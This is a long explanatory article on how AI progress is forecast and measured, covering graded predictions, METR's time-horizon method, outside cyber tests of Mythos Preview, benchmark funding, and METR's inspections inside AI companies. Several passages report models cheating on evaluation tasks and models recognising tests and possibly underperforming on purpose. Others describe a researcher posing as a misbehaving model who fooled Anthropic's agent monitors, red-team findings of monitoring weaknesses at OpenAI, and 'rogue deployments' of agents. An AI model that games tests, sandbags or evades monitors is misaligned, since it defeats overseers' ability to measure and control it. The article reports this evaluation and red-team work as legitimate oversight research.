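Todd's verdict on company leaders is hard to reconcile with their best-known predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such statements, marks this as false "in the relevant sense". The review rejects lines of code as a measure, and a grader who counted them might have been more lenient. In 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, a prediction the review rates as mostly false.

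Sam Altman predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this prediction as missed, along with those by Amodei and Musk. Altman has a stronger case than Musk for disputing the grade, because many programmers were handing work to agents in 2025 and nobody had said how many agents would count as joining the workforce.

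These graders and Todd measure different things. A grader who looks only at the deadline gives the same mark to a prediction that comes true a few months late and one that never comes true. The AI engineer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That didn't happen, so his Brier score was a poor 0.36, while a 1% forecast would have scored an almost perfect 0.0001. But according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about nine months after McLau's deadline, whereas the typical AI researcher had expected this around 2054. The solution hasn't yet been formally validated. If it holds up, McLau had a much better idea of the timing despite his poor score, and a 1% forecast for 2026 would have earned one of the worst possible scores.

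For judging how near AGI is, the size of a forecast's error matters more than whether it missed its deadline. But the leaders have missed many deadlines, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to act by a particular date, such as an investor or a legislator.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, a list of hard tests for AI, by the end of 2025. He was right, and his was the only one of the twelve predictions about 2025 in the review that was graded simply correct. But when Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, forecast the coming advances in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

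Marcus forecast well when he named a particular test and a date only months away, and badly when he dismissed a whole kind of progress. Company leaders usually get the direction right but the date too early, especially when they predict how people will use AI rather than what it can do.

The review warns that people who make bold public predictions about the next year usually expect AI to be impressive, so a list of famous predictions will contain too many optimistic failures. People rarely quote accurate predictions of modest progress. However, overconfidence is common on every side. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website to give 90% confidence ranges for questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no possible result could make more than half of them right. He found overconfidence both in people who expected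 AGI soon and in people who thought language models would never be useful.

Larger predictions will soon reach their deadlines, but they will be harder to grade than test scores. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". Anthropic expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. Altman thinks AGI will probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029.

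### Whether the leaders were skilful or lucky

Someone who predicts rapid progress every year will look accurate only when progress is fast. Todd's 18 months contained no slowdown, so they can't show whether company leaders would have predicted one. Optimists have done worse over a longer period. Years ago, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them, and AI Forecast Ledger marks that prediction as missed. A forecast is good evidence only if the forecaster would have said something else had the facts been different. The same is true of agreement from Goldman's disciple, who agrees with his teacher whether or not the teacher is right.

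AI company leaders have an advantage in short-term forecasts because they know what their companies are about to release and partly control it. Companies work hard to raise their scores on the benchmarks that appear in their announcements, so a leader who predicts a high score may be describing a plan. This is a good reason to believe a developer's forecast of next year's benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to believe its forecast of AGI, because nobody knows how to schedule AGI.

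The scores also contain less evidence than the number of questions suggests. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the mathematical olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. All four results had the same cause: language models improved faster than people expected. Anyone who foresaw that would have done well on every question. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, which would be powerful evidence that the experts understood AI better, but multiplying is valid only if the results are independent. If they were so closely linked that one settled the rest, the combined ratio would be only between two and four.

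The same applies to Todd's list. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and time horizons rose together, and revenue partly followed them, so his comparison shows something closer to one big surprise than five separate ones.

Todd scored the forecasts, but he had also made one himself. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. A finding that nearly everyone was too cautious is therefore convenient for him. In his favour, he reports his misses in detail, and he had no influence over the models' scores. But he chose which forecasts to include and which statements by company leaders to take seriously, and another writer might have chosen differently.

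The 2022 tournament supports part of his conclusion. Its organisers fixed the questions years before anyone knew the answers, and the superforecasters were too cautious in their AI forecasts. The tournament didn't test company leaders as a group, so his finding that they were only slightly too optimistic has much less support than his finding about superforecasters. Most of the panel's forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also fell far short of company leaders' warnings. The panel's forecasts were too low on several of the measures that have resolved, but that doesn't prove the leaders right about the rest.

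### What being right about benchmarks shows about AGI

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, confirms that they were right. AI can already solve mathematics problems that almost nobody can, but the economy looks much the same. One reason is that even $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of US economic output.

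Sceptics can fairly count this in their favour, but it isn't strong evidence about AGI, because people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 could both have predicted small effects by 2026. Economists' larger forecasts mostly concern later years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 forecast by Goldman Sachs of an extra 1.5% of growth a year, and one by three economists of an extra 2.8%. If either comes true, the difference should eventually be obvious.

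In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but their predictions were no more accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by an amount that could be chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Tasks in RE-Bench, an AI research benchmark, have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs going on at once. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't establish that AI can do real research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which it can't measure further progress.

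The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but the most accurate participants were just as worried about the dangers of AI by 2100 as the least accurate. In a later project, the institute brought together about 11 people from each side of that argument to look for questions, resolving by 2030, that might change their minds. The two groups' estimates of the danger differed by about 25 percentage points. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains that the groups expected the most useful question to close only about one point of that gap. They disagreed about danger rather than dates, but the same problem applies to dates, because people can accept the same short-term results and still disagree about what comes later.

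One question in the tournament comes close to a direct test. Forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and AI experts at 9%. Only five AI experts answered (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), so a different group of experts could easily have given a quite different figure. If Bostrom does affirm it by 2030, the superforecasters will have failed much worse than on any benchmark. If he doesn't, both groups will have been roughly right, and the result will be little evidence of which was better.

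The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the definition of AGI. They gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. When the institute asked them after the tournament about cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070. So people may still disagree in 2070 about whether the superforecasters were right about AGI.

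The benchmark results can still discredit particular arguments. A forecaster who put AGI in 2060 mainly because they expected AI to need decades to solve famous problems in mathematics should now give an earlier date or a better reason. The results don't yet weaken a 2060 forecast based on robots being clumsy or on AI still being unable to run a long project without help.

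## Tests that outsiders run on the models

A reader who trusts neither forecasts nor company announcements can look at how a model performs on tests run by outsiders. Once a developer puts a model on sale, anyone with an account and enough money can test it. The tester chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success, and connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, read files and work through many steps. The tester runs each task several times, because the model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and then compares its success rate with that of other models or people.

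A second tester can buy access to the same model and repeat the work, so a mistaken or dishonest result is much easier to expose than an insider's false impression of an unreleased model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known outside measure is the time horizon, which the American nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Models are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours.

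METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do most of them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

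METR then tries the model on a small practice set to choose a suitable scaffold and fix faults that have nothing to do with the model's ability. On a separate, larger set, the model attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and reviewers rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, for a task of any length t. It can be written as

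p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes, so a headline that leaves out the success rate could mislead by a factor of four.

The curve also hides a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

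### The latest figures and their error bars

METR published its newest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the pace from 2019 to 2025 at slightly less than two doublings a year, or just under fourfold, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

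The growth rate is much better established than any single model's horizon. The table shows how uncertain some of the earlier estimates were.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Upper limit 2.3 times METR's estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours if cheating counts as success |

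The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of long ones. METR therefore warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates too. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

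Sol's two figures differ because METR scored cheating in two ways, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR got 11.3 hours when it counted every attempt with cheating as a failure, and about 24 times as long when it counted those attempts as successes. The lower figure is the better guide to what Sol can do without cheating, but it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to properly solve tasks on which it cheated.

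METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can check the arithmetic without paying for new runs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less robust, since a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

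At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. If every human time were wrong by that factor, the dates at which models reached a given horizon would shift by those few months, and the growth rate wouldn't change. The pseudonymous analyst identified one bias that could change the growth rate, though only METR has the data to test for it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than it appears on the chart.

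A statistician's reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), gives a reason to doubt the shape of the curve. Fithian found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, where all the leading models now are, difficulty rises steadily with length, as METR's method assumes.

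### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claim even when they can't use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said the model was a large advance both in finding software weaknesses and in exploiting them. Sceptics suspected that the warning was really advertising. Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and assessed the claims about finding and exploiting weaknesses separately.

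Epoch AI agreed with Anthropic about exploiting known weaknesses. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted the scores of successive models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics had called the two models equal because they relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

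The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running it. In curl, which had already been heavily audited and examined with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, as its predecessors had been, and that its advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

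This result is more useful than a verdict of "hype" or "not hype", and only someone who separated the two skills could have produced it. It isn't wholly independent of the developers, because some of the scores came from their own publications, including scores on a benchmark that Anthropic built and ran on its own models. But Mythos Preview also made big gains on several benchmarks from outside Anthropic, so the company's choice of tests probably doesn't explain the whole jump.

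### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI's own history shows why readers should ask who owns a test. It announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the work until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's record score.

*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, Epoch AI didn't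 explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Epoch AI's accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians differ slightly. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch AI employee wrote that the contract had barred it from disclosing the source of the money. In its later statement, Epoch AI said that nothing prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract only barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but in that case it could have warned the mathematicians without giving the name, and it didn't.

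None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and announcing the one that scores best. Rival developers couldn't do this because they couldn't see the problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. The holdout set lets Epoch AI compare OpenAI's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen with its score on problems whose solutions it hasn't. A January 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data note at Our World in Data states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned, so the conflict of interest remains, although it is now disclosed.

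### Government testers

The UK and US governments each fund a body that tests models, so neither body needs money from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. Both have tested models before release, and both can recruit specialists in areas where governments hold secret knowledge, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

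Developers granted this early access voluntarily. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. AISI has had similar voluntary arrangements with developers. When it set out its approach in 2024, it said that it was not a regulator, would not declare any model safe, and would keep some results private for security or commercial reasons. A tester that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the developer, even when the developer isn't paying it.

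AISI was one of the few outside bodies able to test Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model did better than earlier ones, mainly on simulated attacks that take many steps. AISI builds artificial computer networks and measures how far a model gets towards taking them over. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack on one of these networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had finished it at the time. But the networks were vulnerable by design, and Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, stressed that AISI couldn't tell from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

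Governments also have their own interests. The British department that houses AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their products in public services. When CAISI got its present name that year, the Commerce Department also gave it the job of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. A few months later CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American ones, and the Commerce Secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. The finding may well have been right, and sceptics could repeat the tests because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. Outsiders have no such check on a government's private test of an unreleased American model.

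Both bodies mostly test for particular dangers, and neither tries to judge whether AGI has arrived. A model could help with a cyberattack long before it could do most office jobs. A finding that a model is dangerous or safe in these areas is weak evidence of how generally able it is.

### What outside tests miss

Tests of released models lag behind the newest models. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test each model and skips some. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both already on the market. Developers sometimes offer earlier access, and METR has examined internal models at four companies, but these arrangements come with conditions. For its test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked without payment and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR made its observations in September, and they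 appeared in November.

Test questions can also leak into training data, so testers keep them secret. METR sends its private tasks only through services that retain no data, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on 290 FrontierMath problems that it has never made public. But secrecy makes tests harder to repeat. Outsiders can rerun METR's statistics but not its private tasks, so they have to trust that METR marked those tasks correctly.

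A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. This ability matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only under observation will look safer than it is. It could also distort measures of ability if a model had learned to do badly on purpose, for instance because high scores lead to restrictions, and nobody can rule that out from the scores alone.

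Finally, a low score may be the tester's fault. A clumsy scaffold or a small budget can make a good model fail, so an outside test usually shows the least that a model can do. The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, a tester who allows one attempt will report 20%, but a tester who allows 12 independent attempts and counts any success will report 93%. Epoch AI had to combine both kinds of score in its cybersecurity index, because OpenAI reported some results as the best of 12 attempts and most outside testers allowed only one. Developers also know their models' quirks and have far more computing power, so they can often get higher scores from the same model without dishonesty.

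### Whether any score measures AGI

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which gives AI models a percentage score for AGI. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which leaves out physical skills. The score covers ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

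| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, who disagree sharply about how fast AI is advancing, both co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", so its definition doesn't simply serve one side. Their co-author Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI, and a rising AGI percentage makes such warnings more urgent. But readers can use the individual scores to dispute the total, which they couldn't do with a bare announcement that AGI has arrived.

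The total score is the weakest part. It gives speed and reasoning equal weight, which has no basis in psychology, and a machine could score 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next. Such a machine would be a poor employee even if it excelled at mathematics. The rise from 27% to 57% in about two and a half years also can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because the remaining abilities may be harder to achieve than those already gained. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, the same as GPT-4. Because GPT-5 had already reached the maximum of ten for mathematics, the score couldn't reflect the advances that have since let AI solve open problems.

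Epoch AI's general index has no upper limit, but it raises a similar problem. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points overall, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167, so a different mix of benchmarks could reverse the order. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can say whether general ability is growing exponentially or slowing down. In Fithian's result, for example, two tenfold increases in time horizon required very different amounts of improvement. Even if Lewis is right, a reader can still say that one model is better than another at a given kind of task, which is all that many claims about AI require.

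Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, object that benchmarks don't measure usefulness. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble the complicated work professionals do.

Training methods make this problem worse. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Benchmarks therefore concentrate on the tasks on which AI improves fastest. When METR added tasks that require judgement in November, the results were much less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon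 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised by the results. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to METR's standard on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

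Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside the companies. He calculated an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

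The size of that gap is doubtful. METR hadn't measured the same models, so Naam compared the companies' figures with extrapolations from Epoch AI's index, and critics replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The direction of the gap is more believable, because OpenAI, which sells AI to businesses, reported against its commercial interest that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

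Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of lost jobs. It is a weaker objection to claims about what AI can do, because usefulness also depends on customers. A hospital may refuse to use an accurate system because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes. If AGI meant widely useful AI, its arrival could depend on an insurer's decision, even if the model stayed the same.

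## Inspections inside the companies

Testing a released model can't show how quickly its developer is improving the next one. To judge that, an assessor has to see the scores of unreleased models, the compute that went into each, and how the staff work. Several developers have let METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, look at some of this. METR doesn't charge them, but it discloses on its website that it uses free model access and tokens (the units companies use to meter model use) that they provide.

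### From reading drafts to working on site

METR began by reviewing documents. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that the organisation would start assessing whole companies instead of single models. That made sense, because a company may rely heavily on a model it never sells.

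In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar Anthropic report about Claude Opus 4.6. It received two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published a review of each. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version. Without the first review, readers would have seen only the corrected report and would not have known what needed correcting.

One METR researcher later spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). But the monitors would have detected this almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Nobody could have learned either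 fact from Anthropic's description of its monitors.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, ran a three-week exercise of this kind at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the monitoring it used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified that, according to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny. The site's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers METR's later work at Anthropic.

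### A conclusion METR accepted on other grounds

In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field since its release.

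Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can noticeably change the result of a small survey.

METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. A company could truthfully report that no model can replace its researchers even if AI helps them do several times as much work as before.

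The public couldn't have done this review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its own test suites and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right not to publish that evidence.

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

METR had experimental evidence for distrusting the staff survey. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Random assignment matters because programmers who choose for themselves tend to use AI on the tasks that suit it, which makes it look more helpful than it is.

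The programmers took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary, which the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown reproduces. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted a cut of 38–39%. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. One likely explanation is that watching a model write code is less tiring than writing it, so the time seems to pass more quickly.

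The trial was small and the tools have improved a lot since, so its 19% figure doesn't measure how much AI helps programmers now. But the trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

METR has since repeated the experiment, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data among METR's work on measuring the acceleration of AI research. The tools were better by then, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some held back the tasks they most wanted its help with, so the comparison missed many of the cases where AI was most useful. Measuring AI's effect with a trial like this becomes harder as people depend on it more.

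Surveys are easier to run. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Both can be true, because someone who now makes a chart in one hour instead of three gains little if the chart wasn't worth making before.

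Respondents also estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, around the time that AI slowed programmers down in METR's trial. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but METR had other reasons to think the estimates were too high. Its own staff, who know about the trial, gave comparatively low estimates.

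Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than these, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said it took this seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make the model as useful to the company as having no AI but a staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes this as very unlikely and calls for outsiders to run such surveys.

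### Four companies at once

METR made its first attempt to inspect several companies together from 16 February to 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns "rogue deployments", in which AI agents would run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR asked what harm such agents could do, why they might try to do it, and whether the company's safeguards would let them.

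The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could use in the public report, but they had no other editorial control over it. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

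Taking part was voluntary, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to decline. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies inspected, which did not include Elon Musk's xAI, than about the industry as a whole. It also focused on whether AI agents might misbehave, so it did not establish how much they were speeding up research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined that question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied data that normally stays inside a company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the compute used in each stage, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

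METR worked from records and interviews. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. If Anthropic had supplied false scores, METR couldn't have caught this by running the models. It could still compare the scores with what employees told it, and a deception would have required many people to tell the same false story.

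In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that a computer or another model can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

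The main evidence METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before.

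Unreleased models were important to this result. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its old rate. A single jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first, since both put the newest model above the old trend. Only later models can show which occurred. They run parallel to the old trend after a single jump, but move further above it if progress has accelerated. The internal models kept moving further above it. METR dated each one from the day most employees could use it, which is also when they could start using it to help build its successor.

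| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |

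The confidence interval makes the main figure look more certain than it is. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. The harder the hardest tasks are compared with the rest, the more a model has improved when it solves a few more of them. Changing such assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

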